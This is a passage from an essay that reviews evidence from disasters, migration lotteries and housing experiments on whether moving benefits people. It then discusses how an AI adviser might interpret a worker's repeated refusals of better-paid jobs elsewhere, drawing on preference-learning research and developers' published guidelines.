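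In 2006 the average victim earned about $2,300 less than the matched households. The gap closed in 2007, and from 2008 the victims had higher incomes. Even people from the worst-hit areas suffered no lasting loss of earnings. These averages include many people who never left, since the storm displaced just over a quarter of the city's households within two years. More than a third of those displaced had not returned by 2013.

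Deryugina and colleagues found some evidence for each of three explanations. Living costs rose in New Orleans, so part of the increase in pay only covered higher prices, although their rough estimates suggest that real wages rose too. Wages in the city also went up after the storm. Strong ties to New Orleans may have been keeping people from better jobs elsewhere, since incomes rose most among those who left and never came back.

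That last fact is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if the storm displaced people roughly at random, who stayed away was not random. People who found a good job in another city had a strong reason not to return, so the permanent leavers would include many of the most successful even if moving had not helped the average person. The gains may also depend on the city people leave. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, people from Houston, which had a thriving economy before its own hurricane in 2017, would be less likely to benefit from leaving.

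The evidence from Katrina therefore partly supports the income view, but Deryugina and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the victims were better off. Tax records don't measure grief, lost neighbours or years of upheaval. They add that these harms are probably large, because people tend to stay where they are unless a disaster forces them out. This revealed-preference argument is weaker if people had stayed because they lacked money or information.

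### Four times the income, but less happiness

To learn whether moving makes people better off, researchers have to ask both people who moved and similar people who didn't. Stillman, Gibson and colleagues (2012) did this in *Miserable Migrants?*. Since 2002 New Zealand has held a lottery for people from Tonga, a Pacific island kingdom of about 100,000. In the years studied, an applicant had about a one in ten chance of winning. Winners could settle in New Zealand permanently with their spouses and children if they found a full-time job there within six months.

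The researchers interviewed 101 migrant households about a year after they arrived, and 124 households in Tonga that had entered the lottery and lost. They interviewed most of these households again about three years later. They also interviewed some winners who hadn't left Tonga, and adjusted for them in the same way as in the earlier examples.

By the second survey, migration had roughly quadrupled household income, and households were spending more than three times as much. Answers about how life felt were much less consistent:

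| Measure | Average for lottery losers in Tonga | Effect of migrating |
|---|---|---|
| How often they felt happy in the past month (1–5) | 4.3 | −0.7 |
| Four other questions about mental health (4–20) | 12.5 | +3.2 |
| Step on a ladder from poorest to richest (1–10) | 6.1 | No clear change |
| Step on a ladder of social respect (1–10) | 6.8 | −0.9 |
| Whether income met their needs (1–4) | 2.2 | +0.3 |

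The mental-health questions covered feeling calm, cheerful, nervous and downhearted. After one year, migrants already scored better on these questions and were about as happy as people who hadn't won the chance to move, so a shorter study would have missed the fall in happiness. The mental-health gap was larger by the second survey because scores had fallen in Tonga, where the economy was in recession, not because the migrants' scores had improved.

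The fall in respect is easier to explain. Many migrants had been nurses, teachers or civil servants in Tonga, earning more than about 73% of workers there. In New Zealand they typically started as farmhands, cleaners and labourers, and earned about three quarters of the median wage.

The comparison with the lottery losers suggests that migration lowered migrants' social standing overall, but judging by the migrants' memories alone, it raised men's standing. When interviewers asked where they had stood on the ladders before leaving Tonga, men placed themselves about three quarters of a step lower for wealth and two thirds of a step lower for respect than where they stood now. Women also remembered being poorer, but reported no clear change in respect.

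Stillman and colleagues suggest that the migrants were judging their old lives by New Zealand standards. For example, a nurse who was respected in her village might have put herself on step 7 while she lived there. After several years of cleaning offices in Auckland and seeing how people treat surgeons and lawyers, she puts herself on step 6 and now puts her old position on step 5. She reports a rise of one step, but comparing her with similar people in Tonga shows a fall of one step.

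Neither method is clearly better. Migrants have seen both countries and can judge them on one scale, but they have to rely on memory. The comparison with lottery losers doesn't rely on memory, but it assumes that step 6 means the same thing in Tonga and New Zealand. This assumption probably distorts the wealth ladder results most, since the rich are much richer in New Zealand. A family could have four times the income, and be far better off, yet stay on the same step. The happiness results should be distorted less, because that question is about feelings.

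On the income view, the lottery was an enormous success. Its effect on well-being depends on the measure. Happiness fell, but the standard five-question mental-health score, which includes happiness, rose by at least two points out of 25. Revealed preference favours migration, since only one migrant in the sample returned to Tonga in four years, and the others thought they were very unlikely to return in the next five. An AI system that tracked only how often its users felt happy would have advised these migrants to go home, although almost none of them wanted to.

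The lottery can show how migration affected people who wanted to leave badly enough to enter a draw they would probably lose, but not how the same move would have affected Tongans who had no interest in entering.

### Better neighbourhoods without better pay

Income hardly changed for adults in two other lotteries, one in the United States and one in India, which makes it easier to see how else moving affected them. The American experiment, Moving to Opportunity, ran from 1994 to 1998 in five large cities and divided about 4,600 families in high-poverty public housing into three groups by lottery (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016, *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*). One group received housing vouchers for low-poverty neighbourhoods and counselling to help them move, another received ordinary vouchers they could use anywhere, and the third received no voucher.

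In *Neighborhood Effects on the Long-Term Well-Being of Low-Income Adults*, Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues (2012) found that moving to a less poor neighbourhood had improved adults' physical health, mental health and subjective well-being ten to fifteen years later, but had not made them more economically self-sufficient. They also found that a 13-percentage-point fall in the neighbourhood's poverty rate raised subjective well-being by as much as the gap in well-being between people whose incomes differ by $13,000 a year. Average income in the group without vouchers was only $20,000.

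The $13,000 comes from comparing people with different incomes, who also differ in health, work and much else, so it doesn't mean that the families would have turned down $12,000 to stay in their new neighbourhoods. Even so, this result is the clearest evidence in the six cases for the well-being view over the income view. An agency that measured only adults' earnings would have concluded that the vouchers hadn't helped them.

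An agency that waited long enough to measure their children's earnings would have reached a different conclusion. Chetty and colleagues found that children who moved before they were 13 were more likely to attend college, earned more as adults and were less likely to become single parents. Those who moved as teenagers did slightly worse than if they had stayed, perhaps because the move disrupted their lives. The pattern was broadly similar in Iceland, where young people gained a lot and their parents gained nothing, though the young people who gained included some in their early twenties.

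Boys' mental health is a serious exception. The review *Leveraging the Social Determinants of Health* describes a 2014 study in which Kessler and colleagues followed up children who were eight or younger when the experiment began. Compared with boys in the group without vouchers, boys whose families received the low-poverty vouchers had 2.2 times the odds of depression as teenagers and 3.1 times the odds of conduct disorder, a pattern of aggression and rule-breaking. Girls whose families received ordinary vouchers had lower odds of depression. *Indirect effect, through aspects of neighborhood affluence and racial/ethnic composition* (Krasnova, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difference between boys and girls.

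Some of these boys were in the age group that later earned more, so the same move may have given them a harder adolescence and a higher income. Their mothers may have been happier. Giving the family a single welfare score would require weighing these effects against one another.

The Indian lottery offered better housing too, but most winners gave it up. In 1987 the Self Employed Women's Association, a trade union, held a draw for 497 women in Ahmedabad who rolled cheap cigarettes at home. The 110 winners could rent new houses for less than half the average rent the losers were paying. But the only land the city could find was 7.5 miles from the centre, and the houses took six years to build. The women had entered the draw without knowing where the houses would be.

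Barnhardt, Field and Pande (2016), in *Moving to Opportunity or Isolation?*, traced most of the women in 2007. About a third of the winners had never moved in, another third had moved in and later left, and the rest were still there. Winners had better housing on average, and more of them had a private toilet. But their incomes were no higher than the losers', their health was no better, and their children had no more schooling.

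The winners were also more isolated than the losers. Their adult children lived about two thirds of a mile farther away on average. Among the losers, 93% had someone they could borrow from or lend to for small needs or an emergency, and the share was 9 percentage points lower among the winners. Winning raised the share of women who ever lived in the new houses by only 60 points, so the drop would be about 15 points among women who moved because they won. After an earthquake, riots and an epidemic hit the city, the losers received a little money from friends and relatives, while the winners reported none.

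Some winners built new ties, and winners were about twice as likely as losers to say that their neighbours had worked together on a common problem. But the new ties didn't replace the old ones for everybody. When Barnhardt and colleagues asked winners why they had left, 76% of those who answered named some form of isolation, which included distance from jobs and doctors as well as from relatives. One woman left after her son developed a dangerous fever and she could find no proper doctor nearby. Another woman's husband cycled for an hour to reach his shop.

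This strongly supports the revealed-preference view. The women who moved in and then left knew what they were giving up, whereas a worker who refuses a job in a city she has never lived in may be wrong about life there. The women's reasons also make sense, which matters on the reasons view. A woman who gives up a private toilet to live near a doctor and a neighbour who lends money hasn't lowered her expectations. However, many winners illegally sold or let their houses, so they kept part of the subsidy when they left.

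The two housing lotteries probably had different results because the families were leaving different places. High-poverty neighbourhoods in American cities were often dangerous, so leaving one could bring immediate relief. In Ahmedabad, 86% of the women said it had been safe for a woman to walk in their old neighbourhoods late at night. They had less reason to leave, and the people who helped them in emergencies lived in those neighbourhoods.

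### Why forced movers may differ from willing stayers

The table compares the six cases. Only some researchers asked people whether they wanted to return, so the last column mostly records whether people did return.

| Case | Income | Well-being | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | Much higher for the young, slightly lower for parents | Fewer early deaths and disability pensions among movers | 58% of people who lost their houses came back |
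| Finland | 11–28% higher for displaced farmers, lower for displaced townspeople | Not in the tax and census records | Impossible |
| New Orleans | Lower for a year, then higher than in similar cities | Not in the tax records | Fewer than two thirds of displaced households were back by 2013 |
| Tonga to New Zealand | About four times as high | Better mental health, less happiness and respect | One migrant in the sample; few expected to |
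| Moving to Opportunity | Unchanged for adults, higher for children who moved young | Better for adults, worse mental health among boys | No comparable figure |
| Ahmedabad | Unchanged | Better housing, same health, weaker ties | About half of the winners who moved in later left |

The number of people who returned doesn't show how many wanted to. Many of the Finns might have gone back to their farms if the border had moved again. Earlier research that Deryugina and colleagues cite found that the people who didn't return to New Orleans were more likely to be poor, Black and less educated, and few had owned their homes. Some had probably found a better life elsewhere, but others may have had nothing left to go back to or no money to rebuild.

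None of the six groups closely resembles workers who have turned down good offers. The lotteries left such people out because only those who wanted to move entered. Even among applicants, attachment to the old place could be strong enough that half of the movers in Ahmedabad went back. If the union had assigned the houses to women who hadn't applied, more would presumably have left.

Disasters affect people who never wanted to move, but they also destroy some of what those people were staying for. Suppose a flood ruins the machinist's town, her mother moves in with a cousin in the city, and the machinist takes the $62,000 job. She now earns $12,000 more, which is all a study of flood victims would record, and she has no wish to go back. This doesn't mean her earlier refusals were mistakes, because her mother, her house and her friends were all still in the town when she made them.

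Evidence from forced moves can also understate how well a voluntary move would go. A disaster brings grief, debt and months in temporary housing, and people have no time to choose a good destination or find a job before they leave. Incomes still recovered within two years after Katrina, so a planned move with a firm job offer might go considerably better. The costs of a forced move are therefore no better a guide than its benefits to what would happen if the machinist accepted.

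A worker's age may be a better guide to how far these results apply to her. In Iceland and in the American experiment, people who moved when they were young gained the most, while adults' earnings hardly changed. An adviser could reasonably give the results more weight for a 19-year-old than for a 45-year-old, especially if the younger worker's talents suit a trade that her town doesn't have. But the evidence would still come from people who were willing to move or could no longer choose to stay.

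A closer test would take workers who had already refused an offer, choose some by lottery, and offer them a year in the city with their expenses paid and their old jobs held open. If most of those who went chose to stay and were still glad several years later, that would be good evidence that many refusals are mistakes. But some workers, probably the most attached to their communities, would turn down even the trial year. Researchers couldn't ethically force them to go, so the experiment wouldn't show how moving would have turned out for them.

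## Kin, place and status: whose good a refusal serves

Even a perfect experiment on workers who refuse offers would measure only the effects on the workers. If the machinist spent a year in the city, her mother would be without her for that year, and any child she had would have to change schools. Her refusals may serve any of these people, and if an AI system records them as her love of her "community", the record won't show which.

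Staying in a community can also provide several kinds of good. A mother's company, a familiar street and a reputation as the best machinist in town might each keep someone from leaving. But time together benefits the mother too, while the reputation exists only because other machinists are worse. A model that gives all these goods a single value will go wrong when it adds up the welfare of more than one person.

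### What Danish workers would give up to stay close

Denmark is a good place to value these goods separately because government registers record where people live, where they went to school and where their relatives are. In *The Social Attachment to Place*, Dahl and Sorenson (2010) studied 5,627 manual workers aged 19 to 39 whose workplaces closed in 2002. All of them had to look for a new job, so none could stay just because they had never considered the alternatives. The typical closure affected only 0.1% of local workers, so most could have found work nearby.

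For each worker, Dahl and Sorenson estimated the likely pay in each of 271 townships from the earnings of similar people there. They then fitted the logit formula to the places where the workers took their next jobs. The table shows how much more a job would have to pay each year to make up for being twice as far away, such as 40 miles instead of 20. These workers earned about $32,000 on average.

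| Twice as far from | Extra pay needed |
|---|---|
| Current home | $14,400 |
| Home town | $11,100 |
| Other places the worker has lived | $9,100 |
| Siblings | $1,100 |
| Parents | $1,100 |

Many people's parents still live in the home town, so a worker who stays near one stays near the other, and the model's estimate for the town may include some of the value of living near parents. The estimates therefore don't show that Danes care ten times as much about their home towns as about their parents. The value of the current home also includes the cost of moving and commuting, which is why Dahl and Sorenson don't treat it as mainly social.

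Dahl and Sorenson measured the effect of old classmates by comparing where a worker's own school year had settled with where the years just above and below had, to remove whatever attracts everyone from that school. Workers valued a township with one standard deviation more of their classmates, by this measure, at $12,400 a year.

All these amounts depend on how sensitive workers are to pay, which is hard to estimate here. Among workers with children, this sensitivity was so close to zero that doubling the distance from home appeared to cost $157,000 a year, more than four times their average pay. In a random sample of employed workers, pay had a larger influence than any of the social factors, and the same doubling appeared to cost only $2,200. Dahl and Sorenson suspect that ambitious people dominate the random sample because they look for better jobs every year. They also point out that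 workers know where their relatives live but may only guess what other towns pay. As in Brazil, that would make workers seem to care less about pay than they do.

### Affection, help, insurance and duty

Suppose an observer knew that the machinist stays because of her mother. She might enjoy her mother's company, or rely on her for practical help such as childcare. She might count on a loan or a spare room if she lost her job. Or she might stay out of commitment, in Sen's sense. A paid childminder could replace some of the help and unemployment insurance some of the loan, but neither could replace the company.

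Insurance seems to be a large part of why men stay in rural India. Munshi and Rosenzweig (2015), in *Networks and Misallocation*, asked why so few move permanently to cities, where workers with little schooling earn over 25% more even after adjusting for prices. They point to the sub-caste, a group of thousands of households across many villages that marry only within the group and support one another through bad years. A household that sends a man to the city can expect less support, because the others can't see what he earns and his family could claim to be poor while he prospers. The family also has less to fear from being cut off, since it can fall back on his wages.

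A small example shows how insurance can outweigh a large raise. A farmer earns 100 in good years and 40 in bad ones, which are equally common, and his caste evens this out to 70 a year. In the city he would earn 150 in good years and 25 in bad ones, with nobody to help. His average income would rise by a quarter, to 87.5. But if his utility is the logarithm of his income, as in many economic models, the city is only as good for him as a steady income of 61. That is less than the 70 he has at home, so he should stay.

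Munshi and Rosenzweig found that men were more likely to leave households that were rich for their caste. These households benefit less from the caste's mutual insurance because it redistributes income to poorer members. Men were less likely to leave households with risky incomes, which need the insurance most. Affection alone wouldn't explain why risk matters. In a simulation, halving the shortfall in insurance for households with migrants raised migration from 4% to 9%. Nearly halving the wage gap lowered migration by only one percentage point.

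Much of these men's apparent attachment to their villages would disappear if someone offered them insurance. An AI system that saw only wages and refusals would miss this and conclude that they care little for money and a great deal for their villages. Their refusals also benefit others, since a rich household that stays keeps supporting its poorer neighbours.

Informal insurance may also keep some Americans in place. Naked Capitalism's *Struggling but Stuck in Rural America* (2017) quotes reporting from West Branch, Michigan, where church groups pay for heating bills and car repairs, often with no questions asked. Civic leaders there say this help, along with help from friends and relatives, discourages people without work from leaving. Nobody has measured the effect, but a worker with an old car and no savings could reasonably value such help more than a modest raise.

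### Counting one tie twice

Family ties cause a further problem when a planner adds up everyone's welfare. *Social and Child Care Provision in Kinship Networks* (2020) simulates households that are drawn to a town both by the care relatives there could give them and by the care they could give those relatives. This is a sensible way to predict where people will move, but a planner who treated both attractions as benefits would count an hour of the machinist's care for her mother twice, once for each of them.

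Whether that is a mistake depends on her reasons. Suppose the machinist's mother values having her nearby at $8,000 a year. The machinist values her own enjoyment of her mother's company at $3,000, and she would give up another $10,000 because her mother needs her. These total $13,000, which explains why she refused a $12,000 raise. A planner who adds the mother's $8,000 gets $21,000, which makes staying look far better than leaving.

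If the $10,000 comes from commitment, however, it is a sacrifice for her mother's good, which the planner has already counted. The benefits to the two women then total $11,000, slightly less than the raise. If the $10,000 comes from sympathy, leaving would harm both women, and $21,000 is the right total.

Even the $11,000 doesn't show that she ought to go. Moving would make her $9,000 better off and her mother $8,000 worse off, and she may reasonably refuse to gain at her mother's expense.

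Relatives' choices can also make a town look more attractive than it is. Suppose a mother turns down a cheap flat near her sister in Florida to stay close to her daughter, while the daughter turns down a move to the city to stay close to her mother. An AI system that learned from each of them separately would infer that both love the town, when both might be glad to leave if they could go together.

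### The place apart from the people

Some people seem to be attached to the place itself. Finland's displaced farmers often left agriculture even though their old neighbours were nearby, which suggests that something besides neighbours had kept them on their old land.

Even the value of local knowledge and memories depends partly on other people. An essay in City Journal about Hazleton, Pennsylvania, describes lifelong residents who stayed in their childhood neighbourhoods despite the city's decline. Other families moved to communities in a nearby valley, where they try to keep up Hazleton's old recipes, local stories and detailed knowledge of one another's family trees. Someone who moved to Texas alone would have little use for that knowledge, but it keeps much of its value if enough neighbours move to the same place.

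To measure the pull of friends separately from that of place, researchers need cases in which the friends move and the place stays the same. Koenen and Johnston (2025), in *Social Ties and Residential Choice*, found such cases in Facebook data on Americans born between 1985 and 1997. Suppose Alice and Bob both graduate in Philadelphia, and each has a friend who moves to Austin, Alice's shortly before she graduates and Bob's shortly after he does. Both have the kind of friend who moves to Austin, but only Alice has one there when she decides where to live. If people like Alice choose Austin more often than people like Bob, the difference is the effect of having a friend there.

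Koenen and Johnston found that friends influence where people live, and added this effect to the standard model of wages, rents and local attractions. Without it, the model can explain why people stay in a poor town only by assuming that the town is pleasant. This matters for advice because a newcomer can enjoy a pleasant river but won't immediately have the friendships that residents have built over decades. Less-educated people also lose more socially by leaving, because their friends are more likely to live nearby.

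But friends are only part of the explanation. Sahai and Bailey (2023) used Facebook records of nearly 20 million people in India and estimated that social networks account for roughly 20% of the relationship between distance and migration. The rest could reflect travel costs, language, a lack of information and love of a landscape.

### Rank among neighbours

A worker may also stay because her standing is higher at home. Suppose the machinist earns $50,000 in a town where the average is $45,000, and the city job pays $62,000 where the average is $65,000. If she moved, her pay would go from above the local average to below it.

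*Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2004) found that people with the same income report being less happy when their neighbours earn more. The data followed the same people over time, and neither selection nor changes in what people mean by "happy" seemed to explain the result. Luttmer thinks the most likely explanation is that people care about how much they consume relative to others.

A simple way to include this in a model is

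u = log(own income) − k × log(average local income)

where k measures how much neighbours' incomes matter. If k is 0 they don't matter, and if k is 1 only relative income does. The machinist's raise adds 0.22 to her utility, and her richer neighbours subtract 0.37 × k. She gains from the move if k is below about 0.58 and loses if it is higher.

Surveys suggest that many people would accept less money for a higher rank. Solnick and Hemenway asked 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health whether they would rather have twice as much as other people, or double that amount but less than everyone else. For income, 48% chose the higher rank, according to Harvard Magazine. The preference for rank depends on the amounts and the type of good. In survey answers quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, 33% chose earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 over earning $100,000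 while others earned $200,000. When every amount was four times as large, 48% chose the higher rank. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* cites a Swedish survey in which people cared a lot about their relative position in income and cars, but much less in leisure and car safety.

Rank is a positional good, which means its value depends on having more of it than others do. When one worker moves into the best-paid tenth, another drops out, so a planner can make everyone richer or healthier but can't raise everyone's rank.

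There is a case for counting it anyway. If the machinist would feel poor in the city, that is part of how her life there would go, just as lower social standing was part of life in New Zealand for the Tongan migrants. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* argues that the harm often goes beyond hurt feelings, because competition for position imposes large economic costs on people who can't easily avoid them. For example, when rich families bid up the price of houses near a good school, other parents must pay more or send their children elsewhere, even if they have no interest in rank. The paper proposes a tax like the charges some governments put on pollution.

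*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* takes the opposite view, arguing that answers to these surveys depend on how researchers set up the questions and what respondents know. It also argues that people's actual choices show that they care about real income. The Tongans who lost standing but stayed in New Zealand fit this view, although people who cared most about their standing may never have entered the lottery.

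Counting rank also produces odd results. The machinist earns more than the town's average and less than the city's, so her move would slightly lower the average in both places. Under the model, with any positive k, this would count as making thousands of people better off, though their lives had not changed. Making a worker's neighbours poorer would also count as having some benefit.

A reasonable compromise is to count rank when advising one person but leave out the pleasure of outranking others when adding up welfare across a population. That total should still include tangible costs such as more expensive housing. Local respect is different because people can often gain it without taking it from others. A town can admire its best machinist, its football coach and the woman who runs the food bank all at once.

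### What residents would choose together

The total amount of friendship and mutual help can grow or shrink, and it shrinks when people leave. Strong ties seem to keep people in old industrial towns. In *Why Aren't People Leaving Janesville?*, Ottinger and Poyker (2022) identified American places where the same manufacturing industry had been a major employer in both 1870 and 1980. When Chinese imports hit these places, unemployment rose but fewer people left. Residents had stronger local friendship networks than people in more prosperous places, and they looked for work differently. Ottinger and Poyker suspect that residents lack information about jobs elsewhere and also value the people around them, but attribute the lower migration mainly to strong local ties.

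If people stay partly for one another, their separate choices may add up to something none of them wants. Imagine a town of 101 families, each with an elderly parent living there. Every family that stays does $200 worth of good a year for each of the others, by checking on their parents, driving them to hospital and running the volunteer fire brigade. A family that leaves gains $12,000 a year, after allowing for everything it would miss. It also keeps the benefit of its neighbours' help, because its parent is still in the town. The table shows one family's annual benefit:

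| | The other 100 stay | The other 100 leave |
|---|---|---|
| This family stays | $20,000 | $0 |
| This family leaves | $32,000 | $12,000 |

Each family is $12,000 better off leaving, whatever the others do. But if they all leave, each ends up with $12,000 instead of the $20,000 it would have had if everyone had stayed. Each departure costs the other families $20,000 in total, and the family that leaves has no financial reason to consider that loss.

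An observer who watched all 101 families leave could correctly infer that each preferred to go, given what its neighbours were doing, but not that the families preferred an empty town. To find out whether they did, someone would have to ask them if they would agree to stay if everyone else did.

Now suppose the parents would move too, so that a family that leaves no longer benefits from its old neighbours. While everyone is there, staying is worth $20,000 to each family and leaving is worth $12,000, so nobody leaves. But if a factory closure drives out more than 40 families, staying is worth less than $12,000 to the rest, and they leave too, even though their tastes haven't changed.

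Real industrial towns have differed in how many people left after their main industry declined. Choi (2023) found in *The Effect of Deindustrialization on Local Economies* that New England's textile towns had no significant loss of population compared with other towns after their industry declined in the 1920s, and that poorer residents were especially unlikely to leave. But Twinam found in *Trade Competition and Migration* that Swiss watchmaking areas lost people rapidly after quartz watches devastated their industry in the 1970s. These results show that a town's population can fall quickly after its main industry fails, but they don't show that weakening ties explain why some towns lost people and others didn't.

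Staying can also harm neighbours. In Zabek's model, people who leave a depressed town make workers scarcer and housing cheaper, which raises real incomes for those who remain. But strong ties to the town make this adjustment very slow. If a town's productivity halves, its population falls by 32% at first, 39% after 50 years and eventually 51%. Real incomes fall by 14% at first and are still 13% lower after 50 years. If productivity halves again, real incomes fall by about a quarter more than they did the first time, while population falls by a tenth less. By then most residents have strong ties to the town, and its low incomes put off outsiders.

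The machinist's refusal may therefore slightly lower her neighbours' wages, but they still have her company and help. Zabek's model includes the wage effect but gives each person's tie to their birthplace a fixed value, however many neighbours leave, so it can't represent a town that empties because people's friends have gone.

Residents might also prefer to leave together but be unwilling to go alone. Munshi and Rosenzweig note that members of a caste who moved to a city as a group could keep monitoring and helping one another. Some castes have done this, but usually only after a large shock that affected many members at once. Without such a shock, each man's refusal may look like love of the village, even though he would happily leave if the others came too.

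### Children

A parent's refusal to move is weak evidence of what is good for a child. Icelandic children, for example, gained from moves that slightly hurt their parents. In a related model, Zabek assumes that parents don't fully consider their children's future incomes. Too few families may then move to productive places, and a subsidy that attracts more of them there can benefit the next generation.

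The ties that keep parents in a town may do little for their children's earnings. Johnston, a co-author, summarises a study of 21 billion Facebook friendships by Raj Chetty, Matthew Jackson and colleagues. Children from poor families were more likely to move up the income scale in areas where poor people had more well-off friends. Close-knit friendship groups and high rates of volunteering were not strongly linked to mobility. The researchers calculate that poor children would earn 20% more as adults if they grew up in counties where well-off friends were as common among poor people as they are for the average child of well-off parents. That estimate assumes the friendships cause the higher earnings, which a comparison of places can't fully establish.

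Future earnings are only part of what is good for a child. A ten-year-old who moves may leave behind all her friends and the grandmother who collects her from school, and her happiness at ten counts as much as her happiness at thirty.

Asking children once they have grown up might not settle the matter either. If the machinist had a daughter, the daughter might grow attached to wherever she was raised, whether the town or the city, and one day refuse to leave it for a job elsewhere. She could be glad of her mother's choice in either case, so her approval wouldn't show which childhood would have been better for her.

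## What an AI system should infer from a refusal and what it should do

An assistant advising the machinist can ask whom she is staying for, and she can correct a wrong guess in a minute. A state agency that wants to help ten thousand workers who have lost their jobs to AI can't interview all of them, so it may rely on a model of how such workers choose. The agency only needs to know how many workers refuse for each reason, so some errors about individuals can cancel out. But if the model makes the same error about everyone, such as assuming that workers who can't sell their houses stay because they love the town, the errors won't cancel out however many workers it covers.

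### Allowing for mistakes

Preference learning usually treats any departure from a person's best choice as random noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) argue in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that people's mistakes are more systematic than this. They give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict that person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

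Their method infers a person's wants, beliefs and planning habits together. It starts with many hypothetical people, each with a different combination of the three, and calculates how likely each would be to act as the real person did. Combinations that make the behaviour more likely become more probable.

One of the habits is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d periods away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, and moving would cause the machinist 10 units of upset that year and bring 16 units of benefit the year after. If she moves this year, the upset counts in full and the benefit counts as only 8, so she stays. Moving next year looks worthwhile, because the upset now counts as 5 and the benefit as 5.3. She therefore plans to move next year, but when the year comes she puts it off again. A model that ignored impatience would interpret her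 refusals as a preference for home.

Evans and colleagues tried the method on a simulated person walking to lunch. The person ate at a donut shop twice and once reached a vegetarian café by a long detour that did not pass the donut shop. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges thought the person did. This is modest evidence, because it shows only that the model's inferences resemble people's, which may be wrong. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgement.

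The assistant could check for procrastination by asking whether the machinist would sign a contract today for a city job that starts in a year. If she would sign but keeps refusing jobs that start next month, impatience becomes a more likely explanation. But the model also assumes that her undiscounted preferences are the real ones, and someone who thinks she is entitled to live for the present could reject that assumption.

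False beliefs matter just as much. If the machinist thinks living costs are 30% higher in the city, she expects to lose about $2,300 a year by moving, and the system can infer nothing about the town from her refusals. If she thinks prices are the same, her refusals imply that staying is worth at least $12,000 a year to her. A system that doesn't know what she believes should keep both possibilities open. Work from 2026, such as *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, makes beliefs easier to isolate by varying which terms of an offer are certain. With one worker, it is easier to ask what she thinks a house in the city costs.

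### Counting more than refusals

A refusal is one of many behaviours that could reveal what a worker wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret almost any behaviour as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed them. The system has to work out what the options were and what each would have led to. It then applies the logit formula, in which β measures how reliably the person picks the best option.

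For example, a robot that finds a spotless carpet beside a paved path can infer that the residents avoid walking on the carpet, even though it never saw them do so. Likewise, if the machinist switches off a job-search site's alerts when she could have left them on, she probably found them worse than getting no alerts. How she responds is also evidence. If she writes three paragraphs about her mother instead of clicking "not interested", she probably wants the system to know her reason.

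The method combines evidence by multiplying probabilities. In the earlier example, ten refusals left a 70% chance that a worker was rooted. If she then pays for a new kitchen, and rooted workers are three times as likely to do that as mobile or stuck ones, the chance that she is rooted rises to 88%. But if she redid the kitchen to attract a buyer, the system has misinterpreted the renovation.

The method depends on correctly identifying the options the machinist had. If refusing was her only option, the formula gives it a probability of 1 regardless of her preferences, so her refusal is no evidence of what she wants. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system with a wrong model of the person may learn something worse than a designer could have written by hand.

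### The question most likely to change the advice

Jeon and colleagues propose that a system choose its next question by expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the system's uncertainty about what the person wants. An adviser has the narrower aim of finding out whether to do something different.

Suppose a worker has refused ten offers, and there is a 70% chance that she is rooted, a 14% chance that she is mobile and a 16% chance that she is stuck. Suppose also that helping her sell her house and find a carer for her mother is worthwhile if the chance that she is stuck exceeds one third. The table compares three questions. The shares who would say yes are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

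| Question | Who would say yes (rooted, mobile, stuck) | Chance she is stuck after a yes | Chance she is stuck after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| If your house sold and your mother had good care, would you want the city job? | 5%, 50%, 90% | 58% | 2% |
| Would you take the job for $80,000? | 5%, 70%, 5% | 6% | 18% |
| Do you like living here? | 95%, 70%, 60% | 11% | 45% |

Asking about the house and her mother is the most useful, and the adviser also learns from a yes what to fix. Asking about $80,000 yields about twice as much information as asking whether she likes the town, because it identifies mobile workers. But whichever way she answers the $80,000 question, the chance that she is stuck stays at or below one third, so her answer can't change the decision about help. Asking whether she likes the town would change that decision for the 14% of such workers who say no.

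The adviser should look up what a house like hers costs in the city before asking her anything, because her answer about obstacles to moving matters most when the move would leave her with more money to spend.

### Four answers for the machinist

The four views of welfare would have a system draw different conclusions from her three refusals:

| View | What it infers | What the system would do | Its worst error |
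|---|---|---|---|
| Income | She loses whatever the raise would buy after the city's prices | Keep sending city jobs and offer a relocation grant | Urging her for years to leave a mother who needs her |
| Revealed preference | Staying is worth at least the real gain she refused | Stop showing her city jobs | Treating a woman who can't sell her house as content |
| Well-being | Little, until she reports how her life is going | Recommend the place where it predicts she would rate her life higher | Sending her away on the evidence of people who wanted to go |
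| Reasons | It depends on whether she stays from love, duty or resignation | Ask why, remove obstacles and leave the decision to her | Mistaking a considered attachment for resignation |

Some of these errors are harder to notice or reverse than others. The machinist can delete an unwanted email about a city job, but if the assistant hides a listing, she can't object because she won't know about it. If bad advice leads her to sell her house and move, she may be unable to buy it back. An assistant that is unsure should therefore neither hide jobs from her nor press her to take them.

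An assistant should tell her what the raise would buy in the city, ask whether anything is stopping her, and offer to help with whatever she names. If she still says no, it should accept her answer; it doesn't need to decide whether she is acting from duty or love. It should keep city listings where she can find them and raise the subject again when something relevant changes, such as when a buyer appears for the house or her mother dies. Once the assistant has corrected the errors about money that it can identify, the decision is hers, even though someone who holds the income view strictly would say that this approach leaves too many workers poorer than they need be.

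### What developers ask of their assistants

Developers already write rules for conversations like this. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models and is used in training them. Under it, Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life, and should also look past what she wants at the moment to her "long-term flourishing" (quoted in TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness*).

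If the machinist asks for help writing a polite refusal, the two aims can conflict. Respect for her autonomy favours simply writing the letter, while concern for her long-term flourishing might favour first asking whether she has checked what the raise would buy. Asking once is compatible with both aims, but asking again after she has answered would be hard to reconcile with respect for her autonomy.

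In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on real-world ties to its equivalent document, the Model Spec. The section tells the assistant not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. That should stop an assistant from offering itself as a substitute for the machinist's friends, but it doesn't settle how much a job in another city is worth.

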